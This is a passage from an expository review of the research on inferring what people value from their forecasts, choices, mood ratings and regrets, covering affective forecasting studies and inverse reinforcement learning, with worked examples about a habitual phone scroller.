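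It is less clear that the extra questions worked by preventing a misunderstanding. In a follow-up, they raised the average forecast from 3.48 to 4.94. On one of two measures, they also reduced the share of students who misread the general question from 63% to 39%. But Levine and colleagues estimated that this change in interpretation accounted for only 0.14 points of the rise in the average forecast, about a tenth. Their measure of interpretation was crude and may have missed some of the effect, but the extra questions probably also raised forecasts in some other way.

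Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, sorting them by how and when researchers had asked people about their actual feelings. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that this meta-analysis omitted contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some results, and included conditions designed to reduce the bias. The table shows the overestimate in standard deviations, with Wilson and Gilbert's recalculated figures.

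| Question about actual feelings | Levine and colleagues | Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| General, after a delay | 0.80 | |
| General, immediately | 0.16 | |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50 |

The last row depends on only seven studies, including the spring-break study from the previous section. Levine and colleagues coded that study as showing no bias, but Wilson and Gilbert counted the break as a good event when students predicted good feelings and as a bad event when they predicted bad ones. Without the most disputed studies, their estimate for this row falls to 0.35.

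Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that even with the recalculated figures, the overestimate is largest for general questions after a delay. They also reported a new experiment on what counts as a delay. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their average forecast was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Among others who read the full article, those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower than the forecast. But the average was 3.41 among people who first answered two questions about how well written and interesting the article was, and 2.93 among people who first watched a neutral two-minute video.

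Both sides therefore agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. They disagree about forecasts of feelings about the event itself, and another study of the 2008 election suggests that these can also be wrong. In *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings*, Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) asked 73 McCain supporters how happy they would be about the outcome if Obama won. They predicted 1.89 out of 9, but reported 2.73 a week after the election. The students in the study by Levine and colleagues had answered within three days. The longer wait may explain why the two studies' results differ, though their samples and scales also differed. Later research has not settled the disagreement, as some recent studies find overestimates, others find underestimates or no consistent error, and they measure emotion in different ways.

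How much the dispute matters to an assistant depends on the user's decision. Someone buying a concert ticket mostly wants to know how she will feel at the concert, and Levine and colleagues give some reason to trust her forecast. If she is considering a move to California, her general mood over several years matters more, and both sides would expect her to overestimate how much the move will change it.

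### Why people do not learn from their errors

Most people have had decades of practice at predicting their feelings, yet the errors persist. Meyvis and colleagues found that people misremember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, 19 fans of the losing team predicted that their general happiness five days after a defeat would be 3.95 out of 7. It was actually 4.89, but they remembered having predicted 4.47, which made their error seem about half as large as it was. McCain's supporters also remembered a milder forecast than they had made.

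People seem to infer their past expectations from their present mood. In June 2008, Meyvis and colleagues asked students to recall how happy they had expected, back in February, to be if Obama became the Democratic nominee. The students listened to either cheerful Mozart or sombre Mahler as they did so. Those who heard Mozart recalled a higher expectation (6.75 out of 9) than those who heard Mahler (5.54).

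People also overestimate how much a purchase will affect their happiness. Forty students each named something important they were thinking of buying that semester. They predicted a happiness of 7.99 if they bought it and 4.73 if they did not. At the end of the semester, the 11 buyers averaged 6.23 and the 29 others 6.65. With so few buyers, these results can't rule out a modest benefit, but they show no sign of the three-point difference the students had expected. The students also remembered both forecasts as less extreme than they were. Those who misremembered most tended to revise their beliefs about purchases least, although this result was borderline.

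People can also misremember an experience as matching their forecast. Meyvis and colleagues cite a study of cyclists who overestimated how much they would enjoy a trip and later reported having enjoyed it as much as they had expected. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices*, argue that people use general knowledge to make forecasts and fall back on the same knowledge once their memories of an event have faded, so forecasts and memories tend to agree.

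Schwarz and Xu illustrate this with cars. Students predicted, on a scale from 0 to 6, how strongly they would feel positive emotions while driving one of three models. Different groups of drivers rated how they usually felt in their own cars, how they had felt on their latest commute, or how they had felt the last time they drove just for fun. Schwarz and Xu used the market value of each driver's car to estimate the ratings for the same three models.

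| | BMW | Honda Accord | Ford Escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions | 4.53 | 3.10 | 1.91 |
| How drivers "usually" feel (university staff) | 4.99 | 4.21 | 3.38 |
| Latest commute (university staff) | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| Latest drive for fun (web survey) | 4.83 | 4.46 | 3.97 |

The value of the car was clearly related to how drivers said they usually felt, but not detectably to how they had felt on their latest commute. Schwarz and Xu attribute this to attention: an expensive car gives pleasure while the driver is thinking about it, and commuters are usually thinking about something else. In an earlier web survey, only one person had taken their latest long drive just for fun. An assistant that asked a BMW owner how much she enjoys her car would therefore get a misleadingly enthusiastic answer and might recommend another BMW.

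### What a record of forecasts and outcomes could correct

A personal record can prevent both kinds of memory error if it keeps a forecast made before the event and a rating made during or soon after it. Meyvis and colleagues tested something similar with jellybeans. Participants predicted how much they would enjoy a middling flavour after their favourite and after their least favourite. They expected the order to change their enjoyment by 34.5 points on average, but the actual change when they ate the jellybeans was only 8.9 points. Some participants were then shown their original forecasts, and everyone made similar predictions about ice cream. The predicted effect of order was 31.8 points smaller for ice cream than for jellybeans among those reminded of their forecasts, and 11.9 points smaller among the rest.

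This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the reminder. The published averages imply that the reminded group's forecasts were already larger before the reminder, at about 41 points against 30, so they had more room to drop. Its ice-cream forecasts then averaged about 9 points, compared with 18 for the other group. That difference is still useful, but more than half of the apparent advantage came from the gap in starting forecasts.

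Asking people how they feel may also improve their forecasts of their feelings. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) reports that people's forecasts became more accurate over repeated tasks, such as deciding whether to give money to someone, when they reported their feelings along the way. Repeating the tasks without these reports did not produce the same improvement. However, the improvement was not related to what people chose, so better forecasts may not lead to better decisions.

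The assistant could also correct forecasts itself by fitting a line to a person's past forecasts and ratings:

expected feeling = a + b × forecast

Suppose someone's forecasts for weekends away average 8 out of 10 and her ratings during the trips average 6.5. Each extra point in her forecast goes with an extra half point in her rating, so the slope b is 0.5. If she predicts a 9 for Lisbon, the assistant should expect 6.5 + 0.5 × (9 − 8) = 7.

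The two parts of the correction matter for different decisions. If she overestimates every trip by 1.5 points, she can still choose correctly between Lisbon and Porto, because the error is the same for both. The error matters only when she compares a trip with something she predicts more accurately, such as a weekend at home. A low b is worse, because it often means her forecasts barely distinguish the trips she will enjoy from the ones she won't.

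Such a correction has to compare the forecast with a later rating of the same thing. If the forecast is about the trip and the later rating is about her mood in general, the assistant will repeat the mismatch that Levine and colleagues identified. The assistant also has to save the forecast when she makes it. The record may already contain many forecasts, such as a message telling a friend that Lisbon will be amazing, though some of them will just be polite. An assistant that keeps only summaries could easily lose these forecasts.

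The record also contains outcomes only for the trips she took, a gap that better memory cannot fill. Even if her forecasts are right on average, she will tend to choose trips she happens to have overrated, so she will be disappointed more often than not. If an assistant lowered her forecasts to correct for this, and did the same for the trips she turned down, it would underrate those trips.

### Forecasts in plans, wish lists and instructions

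People seldom give an assistant a forecast as a number. They put a car on a wish list, book a holiday or write "never book me an early flight again". All of these are evidence of what a person wants, but they also depend on beliefs about how something will feel. The wish list may reflect how the car feels when she is thinking about it, and the instruction about flights may reflect how tired she was when she wrote it. An assistant should therefore save when and in what circumstances someone gave an instruction, as well as its content. It could then ask about early flights again after a good night's sleep. (A later section discusses when, if ever, it may override a forecast.)

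The way an assistant asks people to predict their feelings also affects their answers. Ebert, Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Forecasting and Backcasting*, had 99 students predict how happy they would be one or two weeks after winning $1,000 for car expenses. Before making this prediction, some students said how they would feel at the moment they won, and others said how they would feel in a week or two, with no mention of the prize. The first group then predicted a happiness of 6.85 out of 9 and the second 7.73, although both answered the same final question with the same information. Predicting one week ahead rather than two made no detectable difference.

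Nobody won the money, so the experiment cannot show which forecast was more accurate. The lower forecast is probably more accurate if people usually overestimate. It also fits the exam experiment, in which students made more moderate forecasts after first saying how they would feel about the grade itself. The order of the questions could explain part of the effect that Levine and colleagues attributed to a clearer question. Whatever the cause, an assistant can first ask how someone will feel about a new bicycle on the day it arrives, and then ask how happy they will be in general a month later.

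### Trying options and asking people who have tried them

An assistant can avoid some forecasting errors by letting people try an option before they judge it. In an early comparison, *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization* (Hui and Boutilier, 2008) studied a PowerPoint toolbar that suggested ways to highlight text. The study covered 18 combinations of how many suggestions the toolbar showed, how useful the best one was and how difficult the task was.

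To measure how much someone valued a combination, Hui and Boutilier asked whether she would prefer to get it every time or to get a mixture, with the best combination some of the time and the worst the rest. The best has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If she prefers a toolbar to a half-and-half mixture, its utility to her is above 0.5. The next question might use a mixture with the best toolbar 80% of the time, and the questions continue until the range of possible utilities is narrow enough.

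Thirteen people answered from descriptions and screenshots. Eight others completed ten highlighting tasks with each option before every answer, so they experienced the mixture instead of imagining it. Those who tried the options gave most combinations a higher utility. Their sessions took about two hours, compared with half an hour for the descriptions, and they got tired.

Hui and Boutilier believe that the ratings after trying were closer to people's real preferences, but they acknowledge their experiment could not prove it. The evidence for a difference is also weak. An overall test found a difference, but it compared 18 averages from only 21 people, and just one of the 18 differed significantly when tested separately.

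To save time, Hui and Boutilier gave a third group a short practice session and then had them answer from descriptions. This group valued the toolbar less than people who had no practice. Hui and Boutilier suspect that a short session was enough to show how tedious it is to search through suggestions but not how much effort the toolbar saves over many tasks. If they are right, a trial that is too short can be worse than none. A fourth group also tried the options for five of the questions, and their answers were closer to those of the people who tried everything. This took an hour.

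Trials can also mislead in the opposite direction. Schwarz and Xu point out that a test drive feels wonderful because the driver is paying attention to the car, whereas after a few weeks of ownership she will be thinking about other things. Ideally, a person choosing a car should borrow it until the novelty wears off, and the assistant should ask how she felt on an ordinary day. A month-long trial is much easier to arrange for software than for a car, and it is impossible for having children.

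For decisions like that, other people's experience may be a better guide than imagination. The dialysis study gives indirect evidence, since healthy people predicted a mood of −0.4 for themselves on dialysis, but patients averaged 0.7. Coleman cites a similar result for chronic conditions such as asthma and diabetes. Healthy people expected those who had them to rate their happiness at 3.9 out of 9, but the actual average was 5.9. A healthy person would probably have made a better forecast by using the patients' average. This is uncertain because neither study followed healthy people until they became ill, and those who adapt well may be more likely to take part in research.

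Schwarz and Xu also advise people to pay attention to the experience of others, but their car study shows that the answers depend on what people are asked. Reviews in which BMW owners describe how they usually feel while driving would confirm the error, whereas reports of their latest commute would correct it. An assistant would also have to find people who are similar to the user in the relevant ways. The people Hui and Boutilier studied differed widely in what they valued even in a simple toolbar, so the average could be wrong for many of them.

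### Predicting what one will do

People can also be wrong about their own future behaviour. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, with a chatbot available just below the answer box. Participants used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group who only read the tasks said they would use AI on 33%. For the easier versions, actual use was 38% and predicted use was 20%.

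This error is about behaviour, not feeling, and it is not certain that any individual made it. Yu and colleagues compared two groups, so they could not check anyone's forecast against what that person did. They also asked people in the second group how they would prefer to complete each task, which is not quite the same as asking what they would do, since someone may prefer to do sums herself but still use a chatbot when one is available.

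Another experiment compared people's forecasts of time and effort with the results. They expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, and on the easier versions it made them about 10 seconds slower. They were better at predicting effort, which is closer to a feeling. On a seven-point scale, they expected AI to reduce mental effort by 0.90 points, and the actual reduction was 0.62. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But people spent an average of 48.7 seconds just writing the prompt, and a better model would not have reduced that time much.

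An assistant's log would show the 47% but not the 33%. Many people may have used the chatbot for simple sums because they wrongly expected it to save time, so the log alone would not establish that they value this help. Their use also depended on what they had just been doing. In a third experiment, people who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had to do the first two alone.

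## Choices: why behaviour alone does not identify what a person values

Most records of behaviour, like the chatbot log, fit several accounts of what a person values. But choices make up much of a personal record, so an assistant has to know how much it can infer from them.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an analyst first describes the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, and how each action leads to the next situation. The analyst then searches for a reward function that would explain what the person did. This function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with a method that economists developed separately, using very similar mathematics. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning,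 in which researchers estimated travellers' tastes in routes from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%, so inference from choices can evidently work well for some purposes.

### The noisy-choice rule

People do not make the same choice every time, so most methods assume that they choose better options more often, but not always. The usual rule is:

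P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

Here U(a) is the utility of option a, the sum runs over all the options b, and β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, she picks the best option more reliably. AI researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, and economists call it the multinomial logit model.

The two fields explain the randomness differently. According to Rawat and Rust, economists assume that a person always picks what is best for her at the time, but that the observer cannot see everything she takes into account, such as a headache. AI researchers more often attribute the randomness to people choosing imperfectly. If the scroller skips a night, the economists' interpretation is that she chose what was best for her that night, while the other interpretation is that she may have made a mistake.

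With two options, the rule simplifies to:

ln [P(scroll) / P(not scroll)] = β × (U(scroll) − U(not scroll))

Suppose a longer log shows that she scrolls on 80% of nights. The odds of scrolling are 80 to 20, or 4, and ln 4 is about 1.39. The assistant can therefore infer one number from the log, the product of her rationality and the difference in utility between scrolling and not scrolling. An analyst can account for habit by adding a term that makes scrolling more likely without making it more valuable to her. With that term included, three quite different people would fit the log equally well.

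| Account of her evenings | β | Utility difference | Habit term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong liking, noisy choice | 0.277 | +5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Weak liking, precise choice | 2.77 | +0.5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Dislike plus habit | 1 | −1 | 2.39 | 1.39 |

The two accounts without habit both rank scrolling above the alternative, so they differ less than they seem to. An assistant that only needs to rank her options can use the wrong β and still get the order right. But it can misjudge how strong her preferences are when it compares choices she makes with different amounts of care. Suppose she also picks muesli over toast on 80% of mornings. If her β is 2.77 at breakfast and 0.277 late at night, her preference for scrolling is ten times as strong as her preference for muesli, even though she chooses each 80% of the time.

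The habit account is a more serious problem because it reverses the advice. The assistant could suggest leaving the phone in the kitchen, where habit presumably has no effect, but this experiment cannot tell habit from convenience. If she dislikes scrolling by one unit, she should now scroll on about 27% of nights. She would scroll just as often if she likes scrolling by 1.39 units but dislikes getting out of bed to fetch the phone by 2.39. The experiment does rule out a liking so strong that she would fetch the phone every time.

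### Different rewards, same best plan

Habit is one source of ambiguity, but even a perfect planner's behaviour reveals only how much better one action is than another in the same situation, counting everything that follows from each. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. These rewards fit the behaviour perfectly but add no information beyond the behaviour itself.

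In a subtler example, an analyst shifts rewards in time. Suppose someone takes the tram every morning, which gets her to the office early, and she values a reward one step later at 0.9 of the same reward now. The analyst can add a bonus of 9 for taking the tram and a penalty of 10 for being at the office early. When she boards, the later penalty is worth 9, so it cancels the bonus and her best plan stays the same. If the city then reroutes the tram and it no longer gets her there early, the bonus remains but the penalty no longer applies, so the analyst wrongly predicts that she will keep taking the tram.

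Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much of this ambiguity remains under each of the common models of behaviour. Analysts can reduce it by assuming that the reward function has a simple form, or that they already know the reward for one action in every situation. They can also observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. According to a 2021 proof that Rawat and Rust cite, this identifies her rewards up to a constant. A personal record that covers a house move or a change of job may include two such environments. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows how she turns rewards into actions.

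### Why any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the assistant already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her.
2. Her behaviour comes from a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, the procedure that turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her skills and biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces what she does.
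3. Choose any reward function at all. One compatible planner ignores the reward and simply does what she does. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
4. The assistant could try to choose the simplest compatible pair, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any compatible pair generates her behaviour with one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
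5. Several absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, she wants nothing and just acts as she does. In another, she wants exactly what she is doing at every moment. In a third, she wants the opposite and always picks the worst option. Each needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more lines of code.
6. A pair that most people would find reasonable needs additional information, such as how strong each of her biases is. A preference for simplicity will therefore tend to select an absurd pair.

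The third step is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but correct. The fourth and fifth depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also found that measures of complexity that count a program's running time did not solve the problem.

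The last step of the argument is the least certain, and the paper presents it as a conjecture, supported by examples of how much detail a reasonable account of a person's biases would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to include differences like this one. Perhaps a short theory of the mind could generate all these details, but nobody has found one.

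Even if someone did, we could not use simplicity to tell whether the scroller likes scrolling. We can take the most sensible account of her, reverse the sign of every reward, and replace her planner with one that acts on the negative of whatever reward it receives. The new pair produces the same behaviour and takes hardly any longer to describe. This part of the argument does not rely on the conjecture.

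Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show how badly an assistant could do because of this ambiguity. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the worst possible loss. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones on which a person loves stubbing her toe. People reject those functions because of what they already believe about human beings, which her behaviour alone would not establish.

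### What a longer record adds

With more data, the assistant can estimate her behaviour more precisely. If she scrolled on 24 of 30 nights, the number the assistant estimated at 1.39 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3. If she scrolled on 800 of 1,000 nights, the range narrows to about 1.2 to 1.5. But the three accounts in the table still fit just as well as before, with slightly adjusted numbers.

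Bayes' rule shows why this will not change. The odds between two explanations after seeing some evidence are the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. If both make the same predictions, this factor is always 1, so an assistant that starts out thinking liking is three times as probable as habit will still think so after ten years of nightly records. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, makes this point with physical theories. A physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions, but it matters which explanation the assistant uses, because the two lead to opposite recommendations for the scroller's evenings.

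A more detailed record of behaviour can seem more conclusive than it is. Suppose it shows that someone reaches for her phone within four seconds of lying down, before she could have thought about it. Most people would take this as a sign of habit, relying on the assumption, probably a sensible one, that what people do without thinking is weaker evidence of what they value. Without that assumption, her speed might equally well show how eager she is to use the phone.

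### Learning a person's biases from data

One reply is that a system could learn people's biases along with their rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. To show why it is needed, they describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A system that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long things take will infer that the student wanted to finish on time. If the system instead attributes the delay to a weakness for immediate rewards, it might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and then delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

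Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then worked backwards from behaviour to find the rewards. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions, including that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version of the method, they also assumed that the person is close to optimal, and in the other, that the person's rewards are already known for some of the tasks.

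Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was a less accurate planner than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That finding dates from 2019, and a better network might reverse it, but it would still need the assumptions, and the one about similar tasks is doubtful for an assistant. If someone has asked for the cheapest flight, the assistant knows what she wants and can study the mistakes she makes in finding it. Those mistakes may have little to do with what keeps her on her phone at midnight. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

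### Assuming a known bias

Alternatively, developers could take a model of bias from psychology. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much this would help by simulating people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism, and attention only to the most intense moment. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an answer.

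A biased person's behaviour can reveal more about their values than a rational person's, provided the observer knows the bias. In one simulation, a driver is stuck behind slower traffic. If she plans far ahead, she merges into the next lane whether or not she cares much about speed, so her driving reveals nothing about how much she cares. If she is short-sighted, she tries to overtake by going off the road when she cares a lot about speed, and merges when she cares less.

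Chan and colleagues measured this with log loss, which is lower when the observer assigns a higher probability to the true reward function. With four candidates and no evidence, the log loss is ln 4, or 1.386. It was 1.383 after the observer watched the driver who planned seven steps ahead, so the observer had learned almost nothing. It was 0.690 after the observer watched the driver who planned three steps ahead, which is about as good as narrowing four candidates down to two.

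In small random environments, every bias but one improved inference when set to its most favourable strength. This shows that irrationality can help inference, but it doesn't establish that the biases of real people do.

The results were much worse when the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality. Its conclusions could be less accurate than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The observer also did better when it modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting of later rewards but the person ignored everything beyond a fixed horizon.

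This is encouraging in the scroller's case only if she really is short-sighted. An assistant that assumes she ignores how tired she will be tomorrow can correct for that bias when it interprets her choices. But if she has thought about tomorrow and considers the evening worth the tiredness, the correction removes a real preference.

### People who are still learning what they like

Someone may also choose badly because she has not yet found out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer about such a person. Its first case is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify good options for her by assuming that her latest choice is the best one, and the observer's total loss is then at most one unit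 more than hers.

But no method can guarantee that the observer will learn how much she values the other options. If she tries several genres and settles on thrillers, she may stop watching comedies, and the observer will never find out whether she likes them almost as much. An assistant would need to know this to choose something else when no thrillers are available.

An observer can learn more from someone who keeps choosing noisily while her estimates of the options approach the truth. She still watches an occasional comedy, and how often she does shows how much less she likes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for this kind of learner, an observer can recover the rewards themselves from the share of times she picks each option, once it fixes the sum of the rewards.

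Both models assume that people learn from experience. The previous section gave reasons to doubt this for feelings, since people misremember both what they expected and how things felt. The scroller has spent hundreds of evenings watching videos, but she may still be wrong about whether she enjoys them.

### Shared judgements about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of solving this problem. They observe that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Behaviour alone cannot justify such judgements, so people must share further assumptions, which the paper calls normative assumptions. One example is that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that someone wanted to fail.

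This seems the most promising reply for an assistant. If the scroller deletes the video app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Tuesday night, most people would probably call Tuesday a lapse. A language model trained on human writing has presumably picked up many such judgements, a resource developers lacked in 2017. The assistant could also state the assumption ("I'm treating Tuesday as a slip") and let her reject it.

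However, these judgements vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about risky choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people assess their own values. Shared judgements can rule out the idea that she hates everything she does, but they are less useful for harder questions, such as whether two hours of videos after a tiring day is a lapse or a reasonable way to rest.

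### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so developers need to know whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that it can when actions vary continuously. A person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and the observer can still infer a reward function whose squared error exceeds half the largest possible value.

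The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour only at the actions the observer sees. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice and prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become more attractive again as that reward rises further. Under this condition, the expected squared error is at most 2/c times the gap between the model and the person's real behaviour, where c measures how strongly the condition holds.

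In another test, ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The observer had to infer the pad's location, and its estimates improved steadily as its model of the players became more realistic.

Even with this guarantee, the assistant can still give the scroller the wrong advice. Suppose β is 1 and the assistant's model leaves out habit. If her habit term is really 0.2, the assistant estimates her liking at 1.39 when it is 1.19, a tolerable error. If the habit term is 2.39, it estimates a liking of 1.39 when she has a dislike of 1. The error is still proportionate to what the model left out, but the advice is the reverse of what it should be. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Everyone knows that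 the player in the landing game wants to reach the pad, but nobody has comparable knowledge about the scroller.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is more pessimistic. It objects to measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions, because a liking of 0.1 and a dislike of 0.1 are very close on that measure but call for opposite actions. It instead uses a distance from 0 to 1 based on how two reward functions rank whole courses of action, where 0 means the rankings are identical. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) had already worked out when a wrong model leads to faulty conclusions, but it did not distinguish small errors from large ones.

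On the new measure, a wrong rationality parameter causes no error, which is why the scroller's two "liking" accounts rank her options identically. But if the analyst is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future or what her actions lead to, the distance between the two reward functions can reach 0.5, which means they are almost unrelated.

The tram example shows how such a tiny mistake can matter. A bonus of 900 now and a charge of 1,000 one step later cancel out if a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value. If it counts for 0.899, the charge is worth 899 and a difference of 1 remains. With a bonus of 900,000 and a charge of a million, the difference is 1,000. Since nothing limits the size of these amounts, any error in the discount rate, however small, can produce an arbitrarily large difference.

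Few people have reward functions with secret bonuses and charges of a million for taking the tram, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. But it is hard to exclude the absurd functions without also excluding the true one. Their theorems concern what an analyst can guarantee, while Hong and colleagues' experiments concern what tends to happen, so the two papers' conclusions conflict less than they seem to. An assistant that recommends films can rely on what tends to happen, but one that manages someone's savings needs something closer to a guarantee.

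### Whether mood and ratings break the tie

A personal record can include more than choices, such as mood ratings. Suppose the scroller rates her mood at −1 while she scrolls and 0 on nights when she reads instead. If the value of an evening to her is just her mood, scrolling is one unit worse than reading. With β at 1, the habit term has to be 2.39 to explain why she scrolls on 80% of nights. Given these ratings, the habit account seems to be the right one.

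That conclusion depends mostly on the premise that an evening's value to her is only the mood it produces. Suppose an evening can also have value that she does not feel as good mood, such as having some time that nobody else can claim. If this value favours scrolling by 2.39 units, then scrolling is better by 1.39 overall, and we can explain her choices without a habit term. Both accounts fit all her choices and ratings, so the record does not determine whether the 2.39 is habit or unfelt value.

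Adding her morning verdict or her wish to scroll less would not change this. Each new signal adds evidence, but how it relates to what she values is also unknown. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, rating an evening is another behaviour, so it too comes from her values combined with an unknown procedure. Chan and colleagues similarly avoid testing their methods on people's own reports of their rewards, because they would never find out if they were wrong about the biases in those reports.

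The assistant can do better if it assumes that each signal relates to value in the same way for every activity. Suppose it has an average for each of three signals (choices, mood ratings and later verdicts) on each of 20 activities, which makes 60 averages. If each signal is a straight-line function of value plus some error, the assistant has to estimate 26 unknowns, which are the 20 activity values plus a slope and a starting level for each signal. It can then estimate what the three signals have in common and detect whether the user chooses scrolling much more often than her ratings would predict.

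That would be useful to know, and is a good reason to collect several signals. But the calculation finds only a common factor, and the assistant has to assume that this factor is what the person values. A parent sitting up with a sick child would also stand out, because parents do this far more often than their mood ratings would predict. Most people would explain the parent's behaviour as love and the earlier case as habit, but they would again be relying on their shared judgements.

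Measuring a person's brain or body would not avoid the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob. She may want the money and believe that her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he will. An observer who could see the calculation in her head might be able to tell which explanation is right, but only if the observer knew which part of the calculation represented Bob's confidence and which represented her cards.

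Asking about regret is more direct, because regret concerns the choice itself. Suppose the assistant asks the scroller, on the morning after each logged session, whether she wishes she had done something else. She regrets three of the ten sessions in which she searched for a particular video, but nine of the ten in which the app kept playing the next video. Neither the phone log nor her general wish to cut down would have shown this difference, which suggests where she might want help. The assistant should also ask after nights when she did not scroll, since she may regret some of those too. This still assumes that her morning judgement is better than her evening one. By morning she is tired and the enjoyment is over, so the assistant is asking when the drawbacks are easiest to notice.

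### Judgements that change between sessions

Another problem is that people do not always judge the same case the same way. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

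On average, people gave an answer other than their most common one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were more consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient than when the features conflicted. Under the noisy-choice rule, if a person gives the same answer 80% of the time, their rationality multiplied by the utility difference is 1.39, the same as for the scroller.

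These figures overstate how consistent people are. Someone who saw a pair six times and tossed a coin each time would depart from their more common answer only about 34% of the time on average, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance. An inconsistency rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing. The 404 participants may also have been more conscientious than the 823 others who passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions.

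Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, which suggests that some people's way of deciding had changed and that they were not just answering carelessly. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others changed in no clear direction. The error rate in predicting choices was 5–16% higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for stable people.

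The kidney study illustrates a weakness in the noisy-choice rule that also applies to choosing how to spend an evening, although the two choices are very different and people may know their own tastes better than their views on organ allocation. If the scroller scrolls on each of the first 24 nights of a 30-day month, then decides to stop and does not scroll on the last six, her average is 80%. An assistant that looked only at the average would infer a steady, mild liking with some noise and miss that she had changed her mind.

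A dated log would show this pattern, and in this respect a dense record is much better than a summary. But the log would not show why she stopped. She might have reconsidered, or had a cold and gone to bed early. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, and that choices alone are poor evidence of which has happened.

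### When choices are a better guide

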